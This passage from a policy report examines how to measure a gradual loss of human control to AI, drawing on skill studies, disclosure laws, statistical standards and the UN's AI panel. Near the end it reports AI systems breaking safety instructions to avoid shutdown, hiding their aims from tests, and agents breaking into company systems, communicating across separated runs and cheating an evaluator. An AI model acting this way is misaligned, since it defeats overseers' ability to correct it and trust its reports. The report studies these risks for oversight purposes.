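The study was observational, and the centres' workload also rose after AI was introduced. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the rate before AI was introduced, which suggests that workload or the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only got used to looking less carefully, a habit they might correct within days.

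Relying on AI can also keep people from developing skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and they were not significantly faster. Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it covers only one short task and a quiz taken straight afterwards. Participants who mainly asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

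Neither study measured whether an institution could keep working without AI, but both give a reason to repeat exercises, since a hospital that passed one year might fail three years later with the same staff. A single hospital would struggle to detect such a decline in its own figures. With 100 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, the margin of error on a change would be about 12 percentage points, twice the fall in Poland, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

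They would also have to keep doing some examinations without AI. The Polish researchers could make their comparison because a trial required the centres to keep working without AI on some days. Once every examination uses AI, nobody can measure the unassisted detection rate without switching the AI off.

### What happens in a real outage

A real outage is in one way better evidence than an exercise, because the people affected have had no chance to prepare. There is little such evidence so far. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and financial market conditions, including trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

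The finding suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for an outage to show up in market data. It is much weaker evidence of dependence. Investors who trade differently for a few hours have not lost a critical function, and they may have waited for the service to return because a short delay did them little harm. A two-week outage would show whether they could go back to doing their own research.

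Outages would provide more evidence of dependence on AI if institutions reported what they did during them. The Financial Stability Board proposes that firms notify authorities of incidents at outside AI providers, and it already has a common format for reporting operational and cyber incidents. A few extra fields could record whether the service continued, whether people or another system took over, how long that lasted, and how much work was left undone. Each outage would then serve as an unplanned test of how well the institution works without the AI. Hospitals and courts could report the same information.

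### Beyond banks

Much of this method could be used in other sectors. The questions about criticality, concentration and substitutability also apply to a hospital or a welfare office, as do registers that include a vendor's own suppliers. Some of the motivation applies too. In November 2025, FSB members noted that disruption at important technology providers could affect the whole financial system (FSB, 2025), and a city whose clinics, schools and benefits offices share an AI model has a similar problem.

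The supervisor's powers transfer less well to other sectors. A financial authority can require a bank to answer, yet most AI reporting in finance is voluntary. A news company or a recruitment agency may have no supervisor that could ask. For public services, governments could set conditions when they buy AI systems. A ministry can require the vendor to name the underlying model and host, give notice of changes and allow a yearly exercise in which the system is switched off. Getting such information from private firms would be harder without a new law.

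The analogy with finance does not hold when the AI works perfectly. Financial stability concerns what happens when a service fails, but people can lose control while every service runs without interruption. Suppose a country's banks use ten different AI models from ten vendors, none of which ever fails, and any bank can switch to another within an hour. The AI systems make every loan decision, and no one at the banks remembers how to assess a borrower. By the FSB's measures of dependence, the country would still look safe, because concentration is low, substitutability is high and the incident register is empty.

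Reliable AI could weaken people's ability to take over when it fails. Staff at a bank whose AI never fails get no practice at working without it, unlike staff at a bank where it fails every few months. A financial supervisor would rightly prefer the bank with the more reliable AI, but someone monitoring human control would also want to know whether its staff could still do the work themselves.

One indicator on the FSB's list, the degree of automated decision-making in AI systems, comes closer to this concern. It includes how far firms keep a person involved. The FSB categorizes it under the risk that a model is wrong, but monitoring gradual disempowerment would require the same figure even when models are accurate.

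## Who holds the data and how national figures become comparable

No single organisation knows how often people still make the decisions in a country's banks, clinics and welfare offices. AI companies keep logs of what customers ask their models to do. The organisations that use the models keep records of the decisions, and sometimes of who reviewed them. Regulators can demand records within one sector, and national statistics offices can survey a whole economy. UN agencies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy members, could then compare countries' figures.

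### What each collector can see

The motives in the last column follow from each collector's position. They are reasons for caution, and no evidence that anyone has misreported.

| Collector | What it can see | What it can compel | Why it might withhold or flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests and answers across all its customers | Only what its contracts allow | Signs of harm invite regulation, and usage figures help rivals |
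| Organisation that uses AI | Each decision, its reviewer and any appeal | Records from its own staff | Admitting that nobody reads the files could lose it a lawsuit |
| Sector regulator | Records of the firms it supervises | Answers from those firms, within its legal powers | A bad figure suggests poor supervision |
| National statistics office | A sample of firms or households across the country | Answers, where the law makes a survey compulsory | Ministers who set its budget may prefer other questions |
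| OECD | Public data and what its members report | Nothing from companies | Members help choose the measures that describe them |
| UN bodies | What most of the world's governments report | Nothing from companies | Governments can resist an unwelcome measure |

An AI company and its customers each see only part of a decision. The company's logs might show that a bank sent 10,000 loan applications to a model in March, but not how many of the model's answers the bank followed. The bank has a record of what it decided but doesn't know whether its competitors rely on the same model. Someone would have to combine the two sets of records to learn how much of the country's lending follows one model's answers.

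AI companies have an advantage over governments because they can apply one definition to users in every country from the first day. However, Goldschlag (2026) warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that one firm's customers do not represent all businesses, and that a firm may stop publishing figures when doing so no longer benefits it. Suppose a company handles 60% of AI use in one country and 5% in another. Its two national figures would share a definition, but the second would describe a small and perhaps unusual group of users.

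Statistics offices avoid this problem by sampling from a register of employers, but their results still depend on who fills in the form. According to Goldschlag, researchers disagree about whether official questionnaires tend to reach junior employees who cannot judge what technology their firm uses.

*Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) describes AI as an issue that international actors govern by producing indicators. Governments that expect these indicators to shape policy have a reason to argue for the ones on which they do well.

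### Trade secrets, privacy and national security

Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share information about their business customers with US statistical agencies. The agencies would match these customers to confidential employment records, much as they already do with firms named in patents, and publish only totals. This would keep the companies' customer lists, which are trade secrets, out of public view. The totals would show whether firms that buy AI hire fewer people, but not who makes the decisions in those firms, so an agency would also need data from the firms themselves.

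Even a published total can reveal an individual firm's data. If only two banks in a region let AI decide loans, and the statistics office reports that AI decided 5,000 there, each bank can subtract its own loans to learn the other's figure. Statistics offices therefore withhold results that would expose individual firms. Goldschlag reports that such gaps affect about 28% of the state-level figures in the US Census Bureau's two-weekly business survey. This complicates monitoring of human control, because gaps are most likely where a few large organisations dominate, and their decisions may matter most.

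If armies and security services keep their records closed, a monitor could still show how much the missing data might change the national figure. Suppose civilian agencies make 80% of a government's decisions, with AI making 20% of those, and armies and security services make the rest. AI's share of all government decisions could then be anywhere from 16% to 36%. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing the 20% figure, which covers only civilian agencies.

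### What the disclosure laws provide

Several governments now require AI companies to disclose information, but they wrote these laws to prevent disasters. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report before releasing a model. The report must include the model's intended uses, supported languages and risk assessment results, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Listing office work as an intended use does not show how many offices use the model, or for which decisions.

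Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Large developers must publish a safety framework. They may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

One duty in the Californian law resembles a regular data series. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are confidential. They also cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could report that this risk is low while its staff handed over most of their research decisions to AI.

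New York's RAISE Act will produce no data before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to file a statement with their identity, contact details and, for closely held companies, ownership, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A new office in the state's financial services department can write detailed rules to implement the act, but it is doubtful whether this power would let it demand usage figures. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers'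 *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, once its rules for those systems apply. These logs could become the best evidence of how often officials change an AI recommendation. But the act lets each organisation keep its own logs and does not require it to report statistics from them. The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents.

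None of these laws therefore provides a continuous public record of how people use AI, but they create reporting channels that a legislature could extend. For example, the legislature might require each large developer to report every quarter how many business customers it has in each sector, what share of use comes from autonomous agents, and how many actions agents took without a person's approval. Statisticians could start with those numbers, but they would still have to find out what the customers did with the results.

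### Why incident counts can miss a drift

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor record cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, largely from news reports. They are useful for studying failures, but the welfare office that slowly handed its claims to software would probably never appear in them, because nothing newsworthy happened at any stage.

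Legal definitions of an incident are narrower still. New York's includes a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, IRMI reports. California's legislature amended its bill to limit some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A year with no incidents would be good news about disasters, but it would not show whether people or AI systems decide housing benefit claims.

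Incident counts can fall while people hand over more decisions. Suppose AI makes 100,000 decisions in a country in one year, and one in 1,000 causes a reportable incident, for a total of 100. Five years later it makes a million decisions, but better models have cut the rate to one in 20,000, so the total falls to 50. Counts also depend on how closely journalists look for incidents, so a rise might reflect more reporting.

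### From a definition to a published figure

Each step in producing a harmonised statistic can alter the resulting figure. Countries have to agree on a definition, test the questions, run pilots, adopt a standard, train their staff, publish results and revise the method when circumstances change.

Suppose a welfare office handles 1,000 claims. Software settles 300 on its own, officials approve the software's suggestion in 400 without opening the file, and they study the other 300. A country that counts only the claims software settled on its own would report that AI decides 30%, while a neighbour that adds the unread approvals would report 70% for an identical office. Even for a simpler figure, the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025, Goldschlag found estimates ranging from 9% to 78%. The highest estimate also covered technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles.

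Experts convened by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, worked on a definition for household surveys between March and July 2025. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) recommends asking only about conscious use, because people often cannot tell when a product contains AI. This is sensible for a survey, but the answers will not capture hidden forms of agenda control, such as job adverts that AI never shows to some people.

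The next step is cognitive testing, in which interviewers ask people to explain how they understood a question. ITU's comparison of existing surveys shows why this is needed. Austria asked whether people had ever used tools that generate content, while Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks about the last three months. A British survey asked about the past month. Someone who tried a chatbot once, a year ago, would count as a user only in Austria. The ITU group wanted more testing before recommending whether to organise questions by activity, such as translating a text, or by area of life, such as education.

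Pilots show whether respondents can answer the questions. Some European countries asked about generative AI in 2024, a year before the whole EU did. Canada added a supplement on generative AI to its labour force survey for Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026). A pilot on human control might ask ten benefits offices in each of three countries how many files officials opened before deciding. If half the offices didn't record this, the countries would have to change the offices' software before they could adopt a standard.

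Adopting survey questions can take longer than drafting them. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024) describes how Eurostat added three questions on generative AI to its household survey. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the legal acts for the 2023 survey were already final and the 2024 survey was almost ready. Officials drafted the questions in 2023, countries asked them in 2025, and Eurostat planned to release the first data that December, three years after ChatGPT came out. The questions cover whether people use generative AI, for what purpose, and why others do not use it, but not who makes a decision.

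EU law also limits the whole household survey to 139 variables, so a question on human control would have to replace something else or wait for room. At a 2025 meeting, members of ITU's expert group worried about lengthening already long questionnaires.

After adoption, statistics offices have to train staff, adapt their computer systems and find the money. They then publish the results, sometimes after a long delay. The US Annual Business Survey of 2023 covered AI use in 2020 to 2022, and its results came out in autumn 2024. The Census Bureau publishes results from its two-weekly survey less than a month after the period they cover. It can do this because the survey is short and most of its questions need only simple answers.

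Revising a measure keeps it relevant but can make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Goldschlag notes that the Census Bureau's broader question on business use of AI raised the reported share of businesses using it from 10% to 17%. If statisticians cannot run both versions side by side, they can try backcasting, or recalculating earlier years with the new method, but this requires old records that contain the right information. For example, an office that never recorded whether officials opened a file cannot reconstruct this five years later.

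### How long standards take

The rules for calculating gross domestic product show how long it can take to update a full international standard. Countries follow the System of National Accounts, whose previous version dates from 2008. In 2020, the UN Statistical Commission, where national chief statisticians approve such standards, asked for a roadmap to a new version, and in 2021 it endorsed the work programme (Singh, 2025). The new standard was ready in March 2025 (Sanchez-Munez, 2026, *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7*), and the UN Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution on it that June.

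Countries are meant to start using the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) in 2029 or 2030. According to *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025), they must first plan, adapt their data sources and business registers, calculate the new figures, and recalculate past figures under the new standard. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which oversees the system, regards the dates as guidelines. Some countries still have not adopted the 2008 version.

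This matters for one of the figures on Kulveit and colleagues' list, an AI share of GDP separate from labour and capital. Previous versions of the accounts date from 1993 and 2008. If the next full revision also takes 15 to 17 years, a new category of income could not be added until about 2040. Countries could publish an experimental estimate alongside the official accounts much sooner, but they would have to agree on its method separately.

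| Measure | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU household questions on generative AI | Drafting in 2023 | First data due December 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| OECD.AI Index | First expert meetings | Published February 2026 | About 2 years |
| Sustainable Development Goal indicators that lacked a method | 2016 | Every remaining indicator had one by 2020 | About 4 years |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Start of the project | Beta version in June 2025 | 5 years |
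| 2025 System of National Accounts | Roadmap requested in 2020 | Countries due to use it in 2029 or 2030 | 9 to 10 years |

The EU could add its questions quickly because a survey, a sample and a legal procedure already existed. Anyone who wants to measure human control quickly should therefore look for an existing survey that can take another question.

### Grading indicators by readiness

Countries can start before every measure is ready, as UN members did with the Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in 2015. An expert group sorted the goals' indicators into three tiers. Tier I indicators have an agreed method, and at least half the countries in every relevant region regularly produce the data. Tier II indicators have a method but too little data. Tier III indicators had no agreed method. By 2020 Tier III was empty, partly because countries had developed methods and partly because the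 UN Statistical Commission had replaced or dropped some indicators.

The same grading would be useful for indicators of human control. The grades below are illustrative.

| Indicator | Probable tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | I | Most countries already calculate it, and it is itself a Sustainable Development Goal indicator |
| Share of businesses that use AI | II | EU countries share a method, but many others collect nothing |
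| Override rate, with a seeded-error test | III | No two countries have agreed on what to plant or how to score it |
| Time that a service lasts without AI | III | Each exercise needs its own design |

The indicators that are most ready to use are also the least informative about control. A monitoring body that waited for Tier I data would track income but not human reviewers. Publishing each indicator's grade would reveal that gap and show funders where a method is missing.

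The Sustainable Development Goals also track the share of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive, which is closer to a measure of influence itself. It measures belief, so it has the weaknesses of any opinion survey, and it does not mention AI. But countries have already agreed on the measure, and a few could add a follow-up question about decisions in which AI played a part.

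### What the UN has decided

The UN Statistical Commission has not decided to measure AI's role in society. At its March 2026 meeting, it supported a new group on AI and official statistics, hosted by Rwanda's statistics institute. The Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) shows that the group will work on making official data ready for AI systems to use. The report's other references to AI concern matters such as safe digital tools in health information systems and statisticians' skills. The Commission only took note of a separate report on measuring information and communication technology.

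At the same meeting, the Commission endorsed a standard survey on participation in political and public affairs, along with guidance on using electoral records to measure it. If many countries ran the survey regularly, they would have a baseline for how people take part in politics before AI changes it much further. The survey would not show whether participation still affects outcomes.

The next opportunity comes in February 2027, when the Rwanda-hosted group is due to report. *Update on ITU statistics work* (Magpantay, 2025) reports that UN members also planned a review of digital indicators for the Commission that year and called on private companies to share data. The current core list has more than 50 indicators, but an early check against UN digital goals found that AI and governance, among other areas, needed more. ITU's experts are considering whether to include questions on AI in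 the household part of the list. Even if they do, the first global AI indicator would probably count AI users.

### What the OECD measures

The OECD has done more work on AI measurement than the UN, but its two main products measure other things. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling objects. Each ability has a five-level scale, and OECD experts rated AI systems between levels 2 and 3 for the June 2025 release. More than 50 experts had worked on the scales over five years, but the OECD still labelled them a beta version because it wanted feedback and a systematic way to update the ratings before a full release.

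Such ratings could help a monitor decide where to look. If AI reached the human level in problem solving, inspectors might check offices whose work is problem solving. But one country can forbid a capable AI system to judge benefit claims while a neighboring country lets a much weaker system settle all of them.

The OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026, assesses how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendations on AI policy. It uses 28 indicators in five policy areas: research investment, the wider conditions for developing AI, governance, skills and preparation for changes in work, and international cooperation (OECD, 2026). To combine the indicators, the OECD first makes the data comparable and estimates missing values. It then puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them and adds them up.

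Putting national figures on a shared scale can mislead a monitor. One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. If the lowest value is 20 and the highest is 60, a country with a value of 40 scores 50. If the highest value then rises to 100, that country's score drops to 25, although nothing in it has changed. Filling gaps in the data can also mislead. If statisticians replaced a missing figure with the average of similar countries, a government could hide a bad result by not reporting it.

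The OECD advises readers not to treat the index as a ranking or an absolute measure, and to interpret year-to-year changes with care, because the indicators and data may change. The index covers only OECD members so far.

A government could score highly without keeping people in charge. It could do well on the kinds of policy the index rewards, such as funding AI research, training specialists, publishing a strategy and signing international agreements, and still let software decide every benefit claim. If good AI policy also sped up adoption, the score might rise as people's influence fell. A monitor could reuse the OECD's experience of collecting and combining data, but it would need different indicators.

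### Companies, surveys or researchers

A government that wanted such indicators could run official surveys, require companies to report data, or let independent researchers take samples, but each method would fail in a different way.

| | Coverage | Honesty | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory company reporting | Every customer of the companies covered, but not people who run open-weight models themselves | Companies have a stake in the result, so someone must audit it | Days or weeks once the rules exist, because the logs already do |
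| Official surveys | The whole economy, but only uses that respondents know about | The collector has little stake, but respondents describe themselves | Weeks in a short survey that already exists, years for a new standard |
| Independent sampling | Only organisations that admit researchers | Researchers can read files and plant errors | Months |

Company reports would be the fastest source, but officials can't tell from a developer's logs whether a judge read an AI's recommendation. Surveys have the broadest coverage, though differences in response rates can distort their results. The US Census Bureau's survey, run every two weeks, gets answers from only about 10% to 15% of the firms it contacts. If 20% of firms use AI, and 15% of those respond compared with 10% of the rest, a survey of 10,000 firms would get 300 responses from users and 800 from others. The estimate of AI use would then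 be about 27% unless statisticians corrected for the difference in response rates.

Researchers can start collecting data before an international standard exists because they don't have to wait for a UN decision. Goldschlag describes a survey in which Yotzov and colleagues, working with institutions that included three central banks, asked roughly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI. But small samples cannot show much about a single sector, and an office with something to hide can refuse to take part. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent for compulsory access by giving approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms.

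The arrangements work best as checks on one another. Suppose a welfare ministry has to report what share of its 100,000 AI recommendations an official reviewed, and it claims 90%. Researchers with a right of access draw 400 files at random and find evidence of a review in 300, or 75%. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The ministry may have lied, or it may have counted officials who clicked "approve" without opening the file. In either case, 400 files would be enough to expose the problem, and the possibility of such a check would give other ministries a reason to report carefully.

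A few willing countries could try this with one type of decision, such as housing benefit, before anyone drafts a global standard. They would need to agree on what counts as a reviewed claim, give researchers access, and commit to publishing the results even if they are embarrassing. Testing the definition could take months. The commitment to publish may be harder to get, and it would be easiest to get before any government has seen its own figure.

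## How international scientific assessments work and what they have found so far

Even if several countries published such figures, someone would still have to judge whether people were losing influence. For example, benefits officials might be opening fewer files each year in one country and more in its neighbour, while the software made fewer mistakes in both. Governments often leave that kind of judgement to a scientific assessment. The best-known assessments come from the IPCC, which UN advisers used as their model when they proposed a panel for AI.

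### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. Its members are 195 governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports. Each assessment cycle usually takes five to seven years and produces three large reports, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, followed by a synthesis.

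| Step | Who does what | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Experts draft an outline and governments approve it | May to September 2017 |
| Author selection | Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected officers choose among them | Early 2018 |
| First draft | Outside experts comment | Spring 2019 |
| Second draft | Experts and governments comment | Spring 2020 |
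| Final draft | Governments comment on the summary | May to June 2021 |
| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | 26 July to 6 August 2021 |

Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on that report, and its 234 authors had to respond to them in writing. At the approval session, delegates can question or reword any sentence of the summary, but the authors have to confirm that any new wording agrees with the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole and do not edit them.

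This process took four years and three months. An AI report published in December 2026 on the same schedule would have begun in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and in early 2024 governments decided that its synthesis should be ready by late 2029. But they failed to agree on dates for the three main reports at meetings in Hangzhou in early 2025 and in Lima that October. Many governments wanted the reports by 2028, in time for the next five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others argued that scientists and officials in developing countries needed longer.

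The IPCC is good at following a slow change from one report to the next. Its authors rate the strength of the evidence for a finding and the agreement among studies, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that people had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and to extremely likely, or at least 95%, in 2013. By 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. Readers can follow the growing certainty across twenty years because the authors kept asking nearly the same question and answering on the same scale.

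### Who takes the measurements

The IPCC does no research or monitoring of its own. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, thirty years before the IPCC existed, so its first authors could debate what the rise in carbon dioxide meant without having to debate whether it was happening. Weather services, satellites and thousands of drifting ocean floats supply much of the other data the IPCC uses. A separate programme, the Global Climate Observing System, keeps a list of about 55 essential climate variables, such as sea level and soil moisture, and specifies how accurately and how often to measure each.

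AI has no such network. Anthropic's index of Claude use goes back only to January 2025, and no international programme keeps a list of essential variables for monitoring human control of AI.

The IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, however, works on methods, and an AI body could copy it before any network exists. The task force writes the instructions that countries use to calculate their own emissions, such as how to estimate the methane from their cattle. An AI panel could write a similar manual on what counts as a reviewed benefit claim, or on how to plant an error without harming a claimant, and leave the counting to national offices.

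### The ozone treaty and its agreed quantities

Scientists who assess the ozone layer have a further advantage, because governments have already agreed by treaty what to count. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lists the chemicals its members must phase out, and each member must report every year how much of them it produced, imported and exported.

The members also agreed on how to add up amounts of different chemicals. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage it does with that of the same mass of CFC-11, a gas once widely used in insulating foam. CFC-115 has a value of 0.6, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 together count as 160 tonnes. Adding parking appeals to bail rulings would require similar weights, but these can't be measured in a laboratory.

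The treaty also requires its members to review their controls at least every four years, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information that expert panels assemble beforehand. The first assessments came out in 1989. Scientists settle the text of the scientific assessment themselves after outside review, without line-by-line approval from governments. The treaty's members decide separately how to respond.

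The assessments can use evidence other than countries' own reports. Member countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 for years, but in 2018 Montzka and colleagues found from air samples that emissions of the gas had risen by about 25% since 2012. Other researchers traced at least 40% of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly.

That check was possible because all the gas ends up in one atmosphere, wherever someone releases it. Decisions leave no such common trace. If a ministry reports that its officials review every claim, someone has to visit the ministry and examine its files to verify that.

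### How the UN panel came about

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended creating a group of scientific experts on AI modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The advisers had spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international debate and concluded that the debate lacked a factual basis, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 without a vote.

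The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Lauren Lovelace, the US representative, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour.

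The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and no country may have more than two. The United States and China have two each, so together they hold a tenth of the seats, though they have about 90% of the leading supercomputers' power. This distribution makes it harder for other governments to dismiss the panel as a project of the AI powers. But it doesn't give the panel access to the records of the companies that hold most of the data, and the United States, the government best placed to press those companies, voted against the panel's membership.

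Even so, the panel produced something quickly by the standards of such bodies.

| Body | Creation | First report | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessments | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | About 2 years |
| IPCC | 1988 | 1990 | About 2 years |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Interim version, May 2024 | 6 months |
| UN panel on AI | August 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 10 months |

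The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced in July.

### What the panel may do

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tasks the panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel must produce one summary report a year, which may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. It can also write thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, set up working groups and consult outside experts. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

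The resolution gives the panel no means of collecting data and no right to demand it from governments or companies. If no one has studied whether officials in a country read the files they approve, the panel can point out the gap, but it cannot send anyone to look. UN staff support the panel within existing resources, and the rest of its money comes from voluntary contributions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in February that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), though its role under the mandate is to assess whether others are doing so.

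The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it could study AI in policing but could not assess whether an army still needed people who might refuse an order.

The panel's future is also uncertain. The Assembly may decide in the session that begins in September 2027 whether to continue it, and the present members' terms end in February 2029. The IPCC had existed for 13 years when it first concluded that humans had likely caused most of the warming. Tracking a slow trend in AI would require keeping the panel going, or at least ensuring that a successor could continue collecting the same data.

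### What the July report found about control and measurement

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and wrote its *Preliminary Report* in three months, over one plenary meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report covers many topics, from crop forecasts to child safety, so it has only a few pages on human control of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's discussion of loss of control is mostly about AI agents that might disobey. The panel concluded that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and noted laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It judged present oversight weak against systems that hide their aims or recognise when they are being tested.

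The panel also criticized how the leading models are tested. The companies that build them largely design the tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel wanted evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. This shift is important because tests of single models cannot detect gradual disempowerment.

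The panel suggested that evaluators could track a system after release through incident reports and anonymised usage data from developers. But developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and they cannot see how people use models that anyone can download. The panel also warned of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI does or blame it for layoffs that have other causes. A survey asking those companies how far AI had replaced their staff would produce too high a figure.

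The panel came close to making a recommendation on national statistics when it wrote that AI's economic and social effects will stay hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give statisticians more access. Goldschlag proposed the same link between company records and official surveys for the United States. The idea now has the support of 40 experts from every region, but none of them can require a developer to open its records.

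The panel says less about autonomy. One chapter has the word in its title but deals mainly with neglected languages, harm to children and companion chatbots. In it, the panel reports that at least 24% of US adults have used chatbots for therapy or companionship, and warns that systems built to hold people's attention can encourage them to rely on AI too much. The chapter does not define autonomy or propose a way to measure it.

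### Snapshots without a trajectory

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed what it could not yet conclude. The most important item for detecting a slow loss of control is that evidence on AI's effects on people and societies provides snapshots, such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". The panel also found that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on civic participation or social cohesion.

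The report also describes a trial in which a second measurement changed the assessment of an AI tool. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring system that gave hints and led them through the steps, and some without AI. During practice, the chatbot group did 48% better than the students without AI and the tutoring group did 127% better, so an evaluator who saw only these scores would have recommended both tools. When the researchers later tested everyone without AI, the chatbot group did worse than the students who had practised without it, while the tutoring group largely avoided this loss.

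Even that trial followed one group of students over a limited period. Tracking a national trend would require repeating the same measurement in the same kinds of places for years. Suppose one team finds in 2024 that staff at a German bank reject 8% of AI recommendations, another finds 5% at a Kenyan hospital in 2025, and a third finds 2% at a Canadian benefits office in 2026. A plot of the three results would show a steep decline. But the rate at each place could have been constant for years, and the rates may differ only because the places do different work with different software. An assessment body could not infer a trend from these studies, however carefully it reviewed them.

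The existing studies are also concentrated in rich countries, large firms and English-language uses. The panel cited work that found employment fell by roughly 15%, relative to others, among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish work that found almost no effect. It took the contrast to suggest that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If so, the US figure can't substitute for missing data on countries such as Senegal or Peru.

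Unlike the IPCC, the panel did not grade its findings on a common scale of confidence. If it again describes the evidence on autonomy as "still emerging" in its 2027 report, readers will not know whether the evidence has strengthened, weakened or stayed the same. The panel could fix this itself by starting to grade its findings now, even if most of the first grades were low.

### The September brief and the pull of sudden events

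The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events it describes. According to the brief, AI agents broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

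The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it listed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. It also warned that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that three conditions had come together: a goal at odds with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let the system do so. The welfare office's software does what the ministry asked, so it would never meet the first condition, and an inspector using Bengio's list would pass the office every year.

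Fast briefs may favour sudden events in general because an incident, unlike a slow loss of control, gives a panel a date to start writing. Newspapers and diplomats also ask about break-ins, and the UN released this brief as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly.

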